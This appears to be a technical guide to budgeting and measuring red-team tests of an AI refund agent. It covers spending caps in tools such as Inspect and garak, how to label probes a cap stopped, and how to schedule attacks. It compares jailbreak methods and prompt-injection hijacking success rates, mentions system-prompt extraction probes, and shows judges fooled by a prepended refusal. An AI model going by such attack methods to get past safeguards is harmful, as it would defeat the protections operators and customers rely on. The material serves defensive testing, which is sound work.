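| Turns | Conversations that go on too long | The cost of each turn |
| Total tokens | Long conversations that the model keeps rereading | Tool charges and price differences between models |
| Target calls | The number of requests to the agent | The model calls that each request triggers |
| Elapsed time | Probes that hang | Fast, expensive calls |
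| Parallel requests | Load at any one moment | Total spending |
| Money | The bill, as far as the program can calculate it | Anything the program can't see or has no price for |

Turn caps are easy to misread because evaluation tools count turns differently. According to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, its evaluation software, Inspect, counts each model reply as a turn. Suppose a customer asks for a refund, and the agent looks up the order, searches the returns policy, calls the refund tool and then answers. The customer sees one exchange, but Inspect counts four turns. Its separate message limit would count eight messages, because it also includes the customer's request and the three tool results.

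Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) describes RAMPART, a framework for writing attack tests while an agent is still in development. RAMPART's *Results and Reporting* defines a turn as a whole exchange, and its *API Reference — Probes* gives a default limit of 25 turns for one type of test. A developer who copied that number into Inspect might get only about six exchanges with the refund agent.

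A token cap can stand in for a money cap if all the models have the same prices. Inspect lets the team weight input and output tokens differently. In the refund example, output costs five times as much as input, so the formula is (input × 0.2) + output. The average target call, with 9,000 tokens in and 600 out, then counts as 2,400 tokens. At the output price, these cost 2.4 cents, which matches the cost estimate. The formula counts reused text in full, so it overstates the cost if the provider discounts that text.

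Time caps can make results depend on how busy the provider is. If the model responds slowly, the attacker gets fewer turns before time runs out, so an attack that worked before may fail. Inspect can also cap working time, which excludes most waiting, such as the delay after a provider rejects a request for exceeding its rate limit. Working time can be undercounted, so UK AISI recommends always setting an ordinary time limit too. Its example allows 10 minutes of working time and 30 minutes in total.

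A low cap on parallel requests protects the service but can raise the bill. UK AISI's *Model Concurrency* warns that when many conversations share a few connections, each one waits longer for its next call. The provider's cache of recently processed text, which Anthropic keeps for five minutes by default, can expire during that wait. The model then has to process the whole conversation again at a higher price.

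### Working down from the run budget

The retailer should first set aside the money for judging, since the attacks could otherwise use up the budget and leave nothing for finding out which of them worked. Judging 180 probes should cost around $3, so $4 is enough. Another $8 can pay for repeating probes that fail for technical reasons and for checking any hits. That leaves $38 for the attacks, which should cost about $35 if the pilot was typical.

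Dividing $38 evenly among 180 probes gives each one 21 cents, but a cap that close to the average cost would cut off many of the longer conversations. Suppose that 95% of the pilot probes cost less than 60 cents. A cap of 60 cents would then stop about one probe in 20. But 180 probes at 60 cents each could cost $108, so the retailer also needs a $38 cap on the total cost of all the probes. To guarantee every probe its full 60 cents, it could afford only 63 probes.

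The pilot's average was uncertain, so the run may well reach $38 before the last probe starts. The program should therefore run the probes in random order, because otherwise the cap will always cut the attacks at the end of the list.

UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations* recommends setting turn and time limits by letting a capable model attempt the task and measuring how much of each it needs. Here the task is an attack, and a pilot against a well-defended agent may produce no successful attacks to measure. The retailer can instead attack a deliberately weakened copy of the agent, such as one without the refund rule in its instructions. The longest successful attack on that copy gives a minimum for the turn cap, because the real agent should take longer to break.

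A turn cap can also become too tight when the retailer changes the agent's model. UK AISI notes that some models write a plan in one turn and make the tool call in the next, so they need more turns for the same work.

### How Inspect enforces its limits

Most limits in Inspect apply to a sample, its term for one test case, which here means one probe. UK AISI's example sets a cost limit of $2 per sample. That permits about $800 of spending over 400 samples, and running every sample three times raises the maximum to $2,400. The run settings in UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* include a cost limit per sample but none for the whole run, so a team that needs a run-wide cap has to add its own.

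Inspect checks token and cost limits when the test program calls a model. According to UK AISI's *Changelog*, since 6 October 2026 it has blocked calls from any sample that has reached its limit. The check counts only what the sample has already spent, so under a $2 limit, a sample at $1.99 can still make a call that costs 15 cents.

The cost limit also requires the team to enter four prices for each model: input, output, writing stored text, and reading stored text. If any model in the test lacks a price, Inspect raises an error, which is much safer than treating the model as free.

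The cost calculation can be wrong even with the right price list. A provider may pass a refused request to a different model, and this probably happens more often with hostile inputs than with ordinary ones. Inspect began pricing such requests at the second model's rates on 6 October. On 19 October UK AISI fixed another fault, which undercounted usage when one call led to several billed requests. Teams using older versions of Inspect may have spent more than their logs show, so comparing the logs with the provider's bill after the first run is worthwhile.

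Limits can be nested. The retailer could cap a whole probe at 60 cents and the attacker model's share at 20 cents, and the attacker's spending would count towards both limits. Message limits work differently, because Inspect checks only the innermost one. If a developer puts a limit of 50 messages inside a limit of 30, the conversation can run to 50.

The effect of reaching an inner limit depends on how the developer set up the attacker. If the attacker runs as a tool of another agent, that agent receives a message about the limit and the sample continues. The log may then show a normal ending even though the attacker ran out of money.

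Developers can also exempt code from the limits. Inspect itself exempts monitors that watch the run and models that approve or review tool calls. This is sensible, because a safety monitor shouldn't use up the attacker's budget. These exempt calls still cost money, so a sample's reported cost can exceed its cap. A model judge can add to the cost, because a sample is still scored after it reaches its limit.

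The largest gap is spending that Inspect does not meter. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.util* describes the checks as "cooperative", meaning that the code that spends the money has to trigger them. If the refund agent runs on the retailer's own server and calls its model from there, Inspect meters only the attacker and the judge. The cap would then miss all of the target agent's spending, which is more than half of the estimated cost. The retailer can close the gap by routing the agent's model calls through Inspect, or by counting the calls itself and charging each one at a fixed price.

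### Why garak's prompt cap is not a budget

garak, NVIDIA's open-source vulnerability scanner for language models, has no money cap among its documented settings. It limits prompts instead. By default it sends each prompt five times and aims for at most 256 prompts in each family of related attacks (which garak calls a probe). A family at the limit therefore makes 1,280 requests.

This cap of 256 prompts is soft because it applies only to families that adjust their own number of prompts, and others can exceed it. According to garak's *sysprompt extraction*, one family that does adjust tries to make a model reveal its hidden instructions.

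The cap can end conversations early. garak's multi-turn attacks allow ten calls per conversation, but they follow up every distinct reply to each message. If each message gets five different replies, one opening message leads to 5 second messages, 25 third messages and 125 fourth messages. garak finishes each turn before starting the next and stops after 256 attempts per opening message, so in this worst case it stops during the fifth turn. Asking for one reply per message would cost far less and allow all ten turns.

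NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration* says that a default run of Auditor, a service built on garak, makes about 79,070 requests, with three per prompt. The default run in NVIDIA's earlier version made about 29,000. If each request cost the refund agent's average of 2.4 cents, the larger run would cost about $1,900 for the target alone. None of the settings listed in NVIDIA's *Configuration Schema* limits spending. A team using garak on a small budget should choose a few attack families, calculate how many requests they will make, and set a spending cap outside the tool.

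### Overspending with parallel calls

A run-wide cap is harder to enforce when several probes run at once. A simple program adds up the cost of finished calls and stops sending new ones when the total reaches the cap. Other calls are still in flight at that point, and the provider will charge for those too. The total was below the cap when the program sent its last call, so any overspend must come from the calls then in flight:

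*overspend < calls in flight × cost of the dearest call*

The most expensive target call can cost much more than the average one. Suppose the refund agent is allowed to make up to five model calls and four courier look-ups before it answers a message. If each model call reads at most 8,000 tokens and writes at most 1,000, the target call could cost 15 cents, about six times the average.

By default, Inspect starts with 20 requests in flight per model and can increase this to 100. If each were a call to the refund agent, the overspend on a $38 cap could reach $3 with 20 requests in flight and $15 with 100. Braintrust's *Understanding concurrency in evaluation tasks and scorers* describes an evaluation tool that starts every test case at once unless the user sets a limit. With all 180 probes in flight, the overspend could reach $27.

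Running one probe at a time would reduce the possible overspend to 15 cents, but the run would take much longer. It is better to reserve the most that each call could cost before sending it, and correct the figure afterwards:

```
worst = the most this call could cost

lock the budget:
    if spent + reserved + worst > cap:
        do not send the call
    otherwise:
        reserved = reserved + worst

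send the call

lock the budget:
    reserved = reserved - worst
    spent = spent + actual cost (or worst, if unknown)
```

The lock stops two probes from reserving the same money at once. As long as no call costs more than its reserved amount, the run can't exceed the budget cap. This depends on the cap on output tokens, without which nobody can calculate a call's maximum cost. It also depends on a limit on how many model and tool calls the agent may make per message.

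Reserving money for unfinished calls can stop a run too early. With 20 calls in progress, the program holds back $3, although those calls will probably cost about 50 cents. When the budget appears to be used up, the program should wait for the unfinished calls to complete and check again before ending the run.

All copies of the test program also need to share one spending total. TruLens, a tool for evaluating AI applications, applies its daily dollar cap to each process separately, so four workers can spend up to four times the budget. The cap resets at midnight UTC, so a run that starts shortly before then could spend two days' budget.

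### Retries, late bills and provider limits

A single call can turn into many requests. Inspect retries failed model calls indefinitely by default, with increasingly long waits, and the OpenAI and Anthropic packages also retry twice by default. Even if the team limits Inspect to 10 retries, one call could in principle lead to 33 requests. Most failed requests probably cost nothing, but a provider may charge for a reply it generated but the program never received.

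Inspect counts a turn only after its retries are over, so a turn cap doesn't limit retries. The program should reserve money for each attempt separately, and count the full amount reserved as spent if it can't determine the outcome of an attempt.

Retrying a call to the refund agent can also cause a second refund if the connection dropped just after the agent issued the first. The program should check the payment records before it retries, or restore the test account and start the probe again.

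Spending figures on the provider's billing page may arrive too late to stop a run at its cap. The retailer's 720 target calls would take nine minutes at the 80 requests a minute in Netguru's estimates. If the billing page lagged by ten minutes, it would show none of that spending until the run was over.

A spending limit on the provider's side is still a useful backstop. The retailer could set it at $60, so that it takes effect only if the program's own count is wrong. The retailer should check beforehand whether the limit blocks further calls or only sends a warning, and how quickly it does so. The attacker and the judge should preferably have separate limits. If they share one, a runaway attacker can also cut off the judge, and the retailer will have paid for ungraded attacks.

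Quotas set by the maker of a testing tool serve a different purpose. According to Promptfoo's *Configuring Inference*, the company limits requests even for people who run their own models. Reaching the limit triggers a warning or, in some cases, an error that cuts off Promptfoo's cloud models. The limit may stop a run halfway, but it has little to do with what the user pays the model provider.

### Labelling probes that a cap stops

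When a sample reaches a limit, Inspect ends it without an error and scores whatever it has produced so far, "nearly always" as incorrect. That is reasonable in a test of ability, because a model that runs out of turns hasn't solved the task. In an attack test, "incorrect" usually means that the attack failed, so an attack that the cap cut short can look like a successful defence.

To prevent this, the team should record how each probe ended separately from the judge's verdict:

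| Ending | What happened | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | The attack reached its planned end or succeeded | Hit or no hit |
| Capped | A cap stopped the attack first | Hit, or no hit within the cap |
| Errored | The software, the network or the judge failed | No result, so repeat the probe |
| Blocked | Something outside the target stopped the attack | No result, with a note of what blocked it |

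Probes that never started because the run had used up its money need their own count. They tell the retailer nothing about the agent.

A probe stopped by a cap can still be a hit, because the agent may have issued a refund just beforehand. The judge should check the payment records for these probes too, after allowing time for any unfinished tool call to go through.

The labels can change the attack success rate considerably. Suppose the 180 probes produce 6 hits, 120 completed probes without a hit, 30 capped probes without a hit, 9 errors and 15 blocked probes. Dividing the hits by all 180 gives 3.3%, but the 24 errored or blocked probes did not properly test the agent. Dividing by the 126 completed probes gives 4.8%, which is probably too high because it leaves out the attacks the agent resisted longest. Including the capped probes gives 6 out of 156, or 3.8%.

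The last figure is the fairest if every probe had the same cap and the team states the cap. A cap on target calls works best for this. With a cap on money or time, one attack may get three attempts and another ten, so the team should also report how many calls the capped probes made. Attacks that adapt until they succeed or reach a limit need particular care, because nearly every miss is a capped probe and a larger budget might have turned some into hits.

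Errors can distort the rate in a similar way. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four samples: one correct, one incorrect, one where scoring failed, and one where the software couldn't read the judge's verdict. Inspect reports an accuracy of 50%, based only on the first two. If the third sample had instead failed during the conversation, the team could have set Inspect to score the unfinished work, and an incorrect score would have lowered the figure to 33%. Averaging over repeats can hide the problem, because a sample with one correct result and one missing verdict counts as fully correct and the summary shows no missing verdicts.

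Repeating probes that hit errors can also skew the results. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* warns that if certain inputs tend to cause errors, retrying gives those inputs extra chances to succeed. The team should compare the repeated probes with the rest before combining them.

Blocked probes are the hardest to label. The retailer's own filter is part of the target, so an attack it stops counts as completed without a hit. A block by a provider's abuse check is different if the check reacted to the test account's long record of attacks, which a new attacker wouldn't have. The attacker model may also refuse to write the attack. By default, Inspect doesn't treat a refusal by a provider's content filter as an error, so it could score the probe as a failed attack even though the agent never received one. The retailer would want to use the setting that turns these refusals into errors for the attacker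 model, but not for the agent, because the agent's refusals are test results.

Existing tools only partly cover these cases. Microsoft's RAMPART labels results as safe, unsafe, undetermined or error, so the developer still has to decide which label fits an attack that ran out of turns. An evaluation toolkit from NVIDIA separates tasks that ran out of time from network time-outs, rate limits and refusals. It identifies rate limits by looking for "429" or "rate" in the error message. Taken literally, that rule would also match "failed to generate", because "generate" contains "rate", so some of the original errors are worth reading.

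For every capped probe, the record should show which cap stopped it, the cap's value, the number of turns and target calls used, the money spent, any retries, and the conversation up to that point. Inspect's log already covers much of this, including the limit that stopped the sample. Inspect also lets an operator change some limits during a run, and logs who made the change, when and why. The retailer needs this information because results from a probe with a 30-minute limit aren't directly comparable to results from one with a 10-minute limit.

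The team can then use some of the $8 reserve to continue a few of the stopped attacks under a higher cap. If any succeed, the original cap was too low for that kind of attack. The 60-cent cap should have stopped about 9 of the 180 probes. If it stopped many more, such as 30, the pilot probably missed the longer conversations or the agent has changed since.

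## Dividing a fixed budget among attacks

Suppose the retailer's budget covers 1,000 target calls. It could make 10 attempts at each of 100 attack goals, or 100 attempts at each of 10. The first plan covers more ways to misuse the refund agent, and the second is better at finding faults that appear only occasionally. An attack that works one time in 50 has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 independent attempts, and an 87% chance in 100.

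Extra attempts help much more on some goals than on others. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) describes a test in which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) hid instructions for five harmful tasks in data that an agent would read. The average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attack had a 57% chance on each attempt, all of them would almost certainly have succeeded within 25. Some attacks must therefore have had almost no chance of success, and repeating them achieved little.

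That agent ran on a model from 2024, but newer models show the same unevenness. According to VentureBeat, in Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, a prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. Against a version that operates a graphical interface, it worked 17.8% of the time on the first attempt. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

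### Counting successes by number of calls

ASR@B is the share of goals that the attacker reaches within B target calls each. Average target calls (ATC) is the number of calls used per goal, where a goal that the attacker never reaches counts as B calls. This invented example has five goals, and the tester stops work on a goal after the first hit:

| Goal | First hit | Calls used if B = 5 | Calls used if B = 10 |
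|---|---|---|---|
| Promise of a refund the agent can't issue | Call 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Refund on a 90-day-old order | Call 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Refund above $100 without referral | Call 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Another customer's order | None | 5 | 10 |
| Staff-only notes | None | 5 | 10 |
| Total | | 18 | 30 |

ASR@5 is 40% (2 out of 5), with an ATC of 3.6. ASR@10 is 60%, with an ATC of 6. If the team records the call number of each first hit, one run with a cap of 10 also gives the success rate at every smaller cap. Plotting these rates against B gives a budget curve.

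Stopping at the first hit saves calls but throws away information about how often the attack works. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, give a standard formula for testers who keep going. If an attack succeeds *s* times in *b* attempts, the estimated chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

*1 − C(b − s, k) / C(b, k)*

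Here C(b, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *b*. Two hits in 10 attempts give an estimated 78% chance of a hit within 5 attempts, even if both hits came late. The formula only works with at least *k* attempts, and they have to be independent, which rules out attacks that rewrite the message after each refusal.

### The best attack depends on the cap

Researchers often test different attacks with different numbers of attempts, so the published success rates aren't directly comparable. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 jailbreak attacks the same limit of 100 target calls per harmful request. Every reply counted as a call, including refusals and replies an attack used for warming up. Three attacks used fixed templates, one used repeated sampling (sending many random variations of a request), and seven used an attacker model to search for a wording that worked.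 The main test covered 200 requests on each of five models.

On Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, one search that used an attacker model reached 60.5% of the goals within 5 calls, while repeated sampling reached 43.5%. At 100 calls, repeated sampling led 96.0% to 91.5%. A team's decision to keep or drop the search could therefore depend on the number of calls at which it compared the two methods.

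The search's early lead is the firmer result, because it amounts to 34 of the 200 requests, while repeated sampling's later lead amounts to only 9. He and colleagues warn against ranking attacks on small gaps at a single cap. But the reversal also appeared in the average over all five models on a second set of 100 requests. The search led by 36.4% to 27.2% at 5 calls, the two tied at 30 calls, and repeated sampling finished ahead by 78.6% to 71.6%. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar reversal on GPT-4.1-mini, where repeated sampling started behind another attack but had overtaken it by 15 attempts.

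The reversal doesn't happen on every target. On GPT-4o, in the main test, the search still led by 85.0% to 54.5% at 100 calls.

A cap should therefore match the attacker the team is worried about. If the retailer locks an account after 20 suspicious messages, 20 calls per goal is a reasonable model of someone with one account, though not of someone with fifty. The team should choose the cap before it sees any results and give every attack the same one. If it can't decide, it can run the larger cap and read the curve at smaller values. Reading the curve this way can be slightly unfair to an attack that spends its early calls exploring, because it might behave differently if its operator set it up for only five calls.

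One attacker-model search outperformed the other searches and repeated sampling at all six caps that He and colleagues ranked, with a success rate that rose from 40.4% at one call to 99.4% at 100. It needed few target calls because it used its attacker model heavily. On Llama 3.1 8B, it reached 60% of the goals with one target call each but averaged 17.5 attacker calls per goal. Another search needed a cap of 13 target calls to reach 60% and averaged 7.1 attacker calls. At the refund example's prices (2.4 cents for a target call and 0.8 cents for an attacker call), the first search would cost about 16 cents per goal and the second up to 37 cents. With a more expensive attacker model, the second could be cheaper.

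Fixed templates seemed efficient in this study. A single template reached 62% of the goals on Llama 3.1 8B with one call per goal, and a set of eight averaged 90.7% across the five models. But once a tester has tried all eight, more budget doesn't help.

Fixed disguises also do much worse against recent models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports about 47,000 attempts with fixed disguises on each of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. A panel of five judge models confirmed success in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. An attacker-model search succeeded on 8.5% of goals against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5, usually within one or two rounds of revision, although a round can include several calls to the target.

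For the retailer, a few fixed templates are worth including as a cheap check, but hundreds would probably waste the budget. These studies tested whether models refuse harmful requests, not whether an agent follows a refund policy, so their rankings are only a starting guess for the refund agent.

### Diminishing returns

The best evidence on very large budgets comes from capability tests, in which a model tries to complete a task and nobody attacks the model. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the tokens spent per attempt raised the success rate on hacking tasks by about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

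If attacks on the refund agent followed the same pattern, and each doubling of calls added 5 points, going from 10 to 20 calls per goal would take 10 more calls, while going from 80 to 160 would take 80 more for the same gain. That would favour spreading calls across more goals, except on goals where a single success would do serious damage. But the pattern may not carry over. AISI is unsure whether it holds outside cyber tasks, and notes that METR's results suggest it may not for some software work.

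AISI also describes a method that the security company Irregular proposed for choosing a cap. The tester divides the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes at each of several caps, then picks the cap with the lowest cost per success. As the cap increases, this figure should fall at first, because very short attempts rarely succeed, and rise again once the extra budget mostly prolongs attempts that will fail anyway.

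This works less well for red-teaming. In the table of five goals, each success takes an average of 5 calls with a cap of one, 9 with a cap of five and 10 with a cap of ten. Choosing the cap with the lowest average would mean stopping after one call per goal and missing two of the three faults, including the refund above $100.

Teams can sometimes predict the rest of a budget curve instead of paying for it. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per goal to predict the success rate at 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method was off by 12.04 points. Their preferred formula starts from the share of goals that have survived *n* attempts:

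*1 − ASR@N ≈ (1 − ASR@n) × (n / N)^α*

The exponent α comes from how the successful attempts are spread across the goals. A larger α means that attacks achieve the remaining goals faster. For example, if attacks achieve 60% of the goals within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, they should achieve about 80% within 1,000.

This formula also assumes independent attempts. Most of the tests used 159 goals. With 40, the error rose from 1.7 to 2.9 points, so the retailer's 12 are probably too few. Spreading the attempts unevenly among the goals also increased the error.

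### A discount for slow successes

ASR gives an attack the same credit for succeeding on its first call as on its hundredth. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, propose a version that deducts something for each extra call to the target, since every call is another chance for the operator to notice the attack. A failure scores zero, and a success scores:

*1 − 0.2 × (extra calls / maximum extra calls)²*

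The cost-aware rate is the average of these scores over all the goals. The discount is mild, since every success scores at least 0.8. It also depends on the cap the tester sets. A success after 10 extra calls out of 20 scores 0.95, and so does one after 125 out of 250. Raising the cap from 20 to 250 lifts the score of a success after 20 extra calls from 0.8 to 0.999.

A cost-aware success rate can also fail to show how early an attack first succeeded. On the three models tested, one attacker-model search had ordinary success rates of 17%, 31% and 60%, and cost-aware rates of 13.6%, 24.8% and 48%. Each cost-aware rate is exactly 80% of the ordinary rate, so the maximum penalty applied to every success. Menon and Cheng explain that the attack used all 20 of its rounds every time, so the penalty reflects how they ran it.

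The metric also leaves out the cost of failures, because a failed attack scores zero whether it used one call or 250. Against a well-defended agent, failed attacks use most of the budget. Menon and Cheng recommend reporting the ordinary rate alongside their metric, but ASR@B and ATC are more useful for planning because they are in units that a team can budget.

### Choosing the next attack

A team with a large library of attacks can't try them all on every harmful request. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) compares four ways to choose from 30 attacks when each request allows only five attempts. The simplest is to try attacks in a fixed order, starting with those that did best in earlier tests. Another is to have a language model rank the attacks for each request, using their past results and descriptions of how they work. A third is to favour attacks that have succeeded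 on earlier requests in the same run, while still choosing some attacks at random. The fourth combines the language model's ranking with the results from the run so far.

The table shows the share of requests for which an attack succeeded within five attempts. The target was GPT-5.2, either alone or behind LlamaGuard, a filter for unsafe content.

| Method | No filter | With filter | No filter and no past results | Tokens for choosing, per request |
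|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 77% | 19% | 19% (random order) | None |
| Language model | 79% | 28% | 55% | About 12,000 |
| Learning from results | 77.6% | 25.4% | 64% | None |
| Language model and learning | 79.8% | 34.6% | 61% | About 12,000 |

The fixed order is hard to beat when past results still apply. Without the filter, the combined method gained less than 3 points over the fixed order while using about 14,300 tokens per request, compared with 3,500. Once the filter was on, the old ranking was out of date and the smarter methods did much better. A team that has just added a defence therefore has reason to distrust its existing ranking of attacks.

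The combined method found the most successes behind the filter, but it used about 65,000 tokens per successful request, counting all tokens equally, while learning alone used about 46,000. Nearly 90% of the language model's input came from a cache, so a large enough discount for cached text would make the combined method cheaper per success.

Learning which attacks work takes enough attempts. *Red-Bandit* (2025) describes a tool that learns which style of attack works on a model, and reports an advantage over a rival method only when the budget leaves enough room for exploration. The scheduling study learned from a benchmark of 100 requests, while the retailer has only 12 goals.

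The order of the requests also matters, because early results influence later choices. Across five orders, the success rate for learning alone varied by 2 to 8 points, depending on the target, while the rate for the combined method varied by no more than 2. If the retailer used learning alone before and after an update, it could mistake a difference of several points caused by request order for a change in the agent.

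### Why chasing hits distorts the rate

A scheduler that sends more probes to successful attacks changes the mix of attacks. Suppose one variant works 2% of the time and another works 20%. Splitting the probes equally would give an average success rate of 11%. Giving the better variant 90 of 100 probes would raise the average to about 18%, so the same agent would look weaker only because the mix changed.

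The recorded success rate for a single attack can also be wrong. If an attack works 20% of the time, and the scheduler tries it again only when the first attempt succeeds, then four times out of five the first attempt fails and the recorded rate stays at 0%. The rest of the time, the second attempt either keeps the recorded rate at 100% or lowers it to 50%. Over many runs, the recorded rate averages 12%.

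*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) proves that, under many common scheduling rules, the recorded average for any one option tends to be too low. After a lucky start, the scheduler makes more attempts, which correct the average, but after an unlucky start it stops trying that option, so the low average remains.

Stopping rules can instead bias the figure upward. If a tester repeats the same attack until it works, then divides one hit by the number of attempts, the average recorded rate is about 40%. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) shows that the overall bias can be upward when the results determine both when to stop and which option to report. A team therefore can't assume that its figure is too low. The usual confidence intervals aren't reliable either, as *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026)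 explains.

Statisticians can correct some of this bias by giving more weight to results from probes that were less likely to be chosen, provided that the program recorded each probe's chance of being chosen and that chance was never zero. But a rarely chosen attack then gets a very large weight, so a single successful attack can change the estimate substantially. It is simpler to choose some of the probes without looking at earlier results.

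### Spending 1,000 calls

The retailer's 12 goals and five variants make 60 combinations. At four turns per probe, 1,000 target calls pay for 250 probes. At the pilot's average of 21 cents per probe, the run would cost about $53. One sensible way to divide it is:

| Part of the run | Probes | Target calls | How the team chooses the probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass | 60 | 240 | Every combination once |
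| Deeper attacks | 140 | 560 | 35 more probes at each of the four most harmful goals |
| Random share | 50 | 200 | Combinations drawn at random before the run |

The first pass should find the easy faults, but five probes per goal is very few. If each probe has a 5% chance of success, five of them have a 23% chance of at least one success. The 35 extra probes raise that chance to 87%.

The extra probes should go to the goals that would cause the most harm. The tasks in CAISI's test varied widely in success rate and potential damage, and CAISI warns against dismissing the theft of a user's files because that attack rarely worked. The retailer might prioritize refunds above $100, repeated refunds on one order, other customers' personal details and staff-only notes. A fault that makes the agent write a rude reply can wait, even if it turned up twice in the first pass.

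When the team confirms a fault in one of the four goals, it should usually move the remaining probes to another goal, because further hits on the same fault add little until someone fixes it. A scheduler that only counts hits would keep probing the same goal. Kazdan and colleagues also favour resistant goals, giving the next attempt to whichever goal has the fewest successes so far. Their reason is that the hardest goals largely determine how the success rate grows with many attempts. They couldn't isolate the benefit of this rule in their real data, although it did well in simulations.

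Some of the deeper attacks should be new. CAISI and its British counterpart developed attacks for one model on a random sample of tasks, then tested them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The retailer could use some of the 35 probes per goal to develop an attack and the rest to try it on different orders and customers.

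The random share gives combinations that failed in the first pass another chance. The team chose these 50 probes and the 60 in the first pass without looking at any results, so together they give an unbiased estimate of the overall rate for an even mix of the 60 combinations, as long as the program finishes all 110. The program should reserve money for all 110 probes at the start and spread the random ones throughout the run.

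Suppose these 110 probes produce 5 hits and the 140 deeper ones produce 21. Pooling them gives 26 out of 250, or 10.4%, but that rate mostly reflects where the team chose to probe further. The team should instead report 5 out of 110, or 4.5%, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. It should list the other 21 hits separately as possible faults to confirm, along with the number of calls used on each goal.

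## Confirming a hit and reading it beside deterministic tests

The retailer's run ended with 26 hits, each based so far only on the judge's verdict. Some may be false alarms, and several may come from the same fault. Repeating every hit ten times would cost about $55, slightly more than the run itself, so the team should read the hits before deciding which to repeat.

### Checking a hit

1. Read the whole conversation, including the tool calls.
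2. Check the payment records and any other affected system to see whether the harm took place.
3. Group the hits that seem to come from the same fault, and repeat at least one from each group in a fresh session.
4. Record how many repeats succeeded, along with the date, the model version and the settings.

Reading the whole reply matters because its opening can mislead. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, give an example in which a keyword search marked a refusal as a successful attack. Judges can also mistake a harmful reply for a refusal. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, took harmful replies that judges had correctly flagged and added one sentence of refusal to the start. Three language-model judges then changed their verdicts in 39% to 88% of cases, although the harmful text was still there. The added refusal also fooled a human reviewer on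 2 of 80 altered replies. A refund agent could produce a similar reply if it apologised that it couldn't help and then called the refund tool anyway.

The team needs the second step because the agent's words don't prove that money moved. Anthropic likewise distinguishes the transcript of a test from its outcome, such as whether a flight reservation exists in the database. If the agent requested a forbidden refund and the code blocked it, the team should log a blocked attempt, because the attack still worked on the model.

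Leaks need a different check because an agent can invent a plausible address. The unique strings in the test records show whether a leak is real.

A fresh session means a new conversation with the test data restored. If the data isn't restored, an attack that obtained a refund may fail when repeated on the same order because the shop has already refunded it.

The team can repeat an attack by sending the same messages or by giving the attacker model the same goal again. An exact replay works well for a single message. In a four-turn attack, the agent may answer the second message differently, and the third may no longer make sense. For longer attacks, it is worth doing both and reporting the results separately.

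The reproduction rate is the number of successful repeats divided by the number of repeats. It should leave out the original hit, which the team selected because it succeeded. If 3 of 10 repeats succeed, the rate is 30%, though with so few repeats the true rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 60%.

Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, measured this much more thoroughly by sending each of 384 attacks 50 times with no chat history. Many attacks had success rates near zero, while others worked fairly often. It is easy to confuse the two after a single attempt, because weak attacks sometimes succeed and strong ones sometimes fail.

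### When the repeats fail

If the payment records show a late refund, the agent issued it, even if the attack fails every time it is repeated. An attack that works one time in 20 has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) notes that red-teaming can serve as an existence proof, which doesn't require a success rate.

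A confirmed finding is one that someone has reproduced, so the team needs another label for this case, such as "harm observed, not reproduced". The observed harm still needs a fix. A hit that rests only on the judge's reading of an ambiguous sentence is much weaker. The team can reasonably drop it if a person reads the conversation, disagrees with the judge and finds nothing in the records.

Sources disagree on how consistently an attack must work to count as a success. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, describe a jailbreak that had worked once but succeeded in only 5 of 10 attempts. They propose counting an attack as successful only if the judge marks it as harmful in every one of a series of checks. garak's *Reporting* describes a prompt that succeeds in one reply out of five as a working jailbreak, because an attacker can keep trying.

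For the retailer, garak's approach is the better guide to risk because a customer can ask for the same refund many times. The stricter rule is useful for removing randomness in the judge. In tests on five open models, Monteuuis and colleagues found that requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and at zero it should always choose the most likely one. A judge at temperature zero can still be wrong, and it will then tend to repeat the mistake.

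### Why identical requests get different replies

Setting the refund agent's temperature to zero does not make every hit reproducible with a hosted model. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Anthropic models at temperature zero. The replies matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a similar test, *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for gpt-4o-mini and 9% for llama3.1-8b.

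Much of the variation comes from how providers run their models. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) explains that providers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can slightly change the calculation. Successive requests may also go to different processors. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny numerical difference can change which one the model picks, and therefore the text that follows. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) adds that providers may update a model or its underlying software without telling users.

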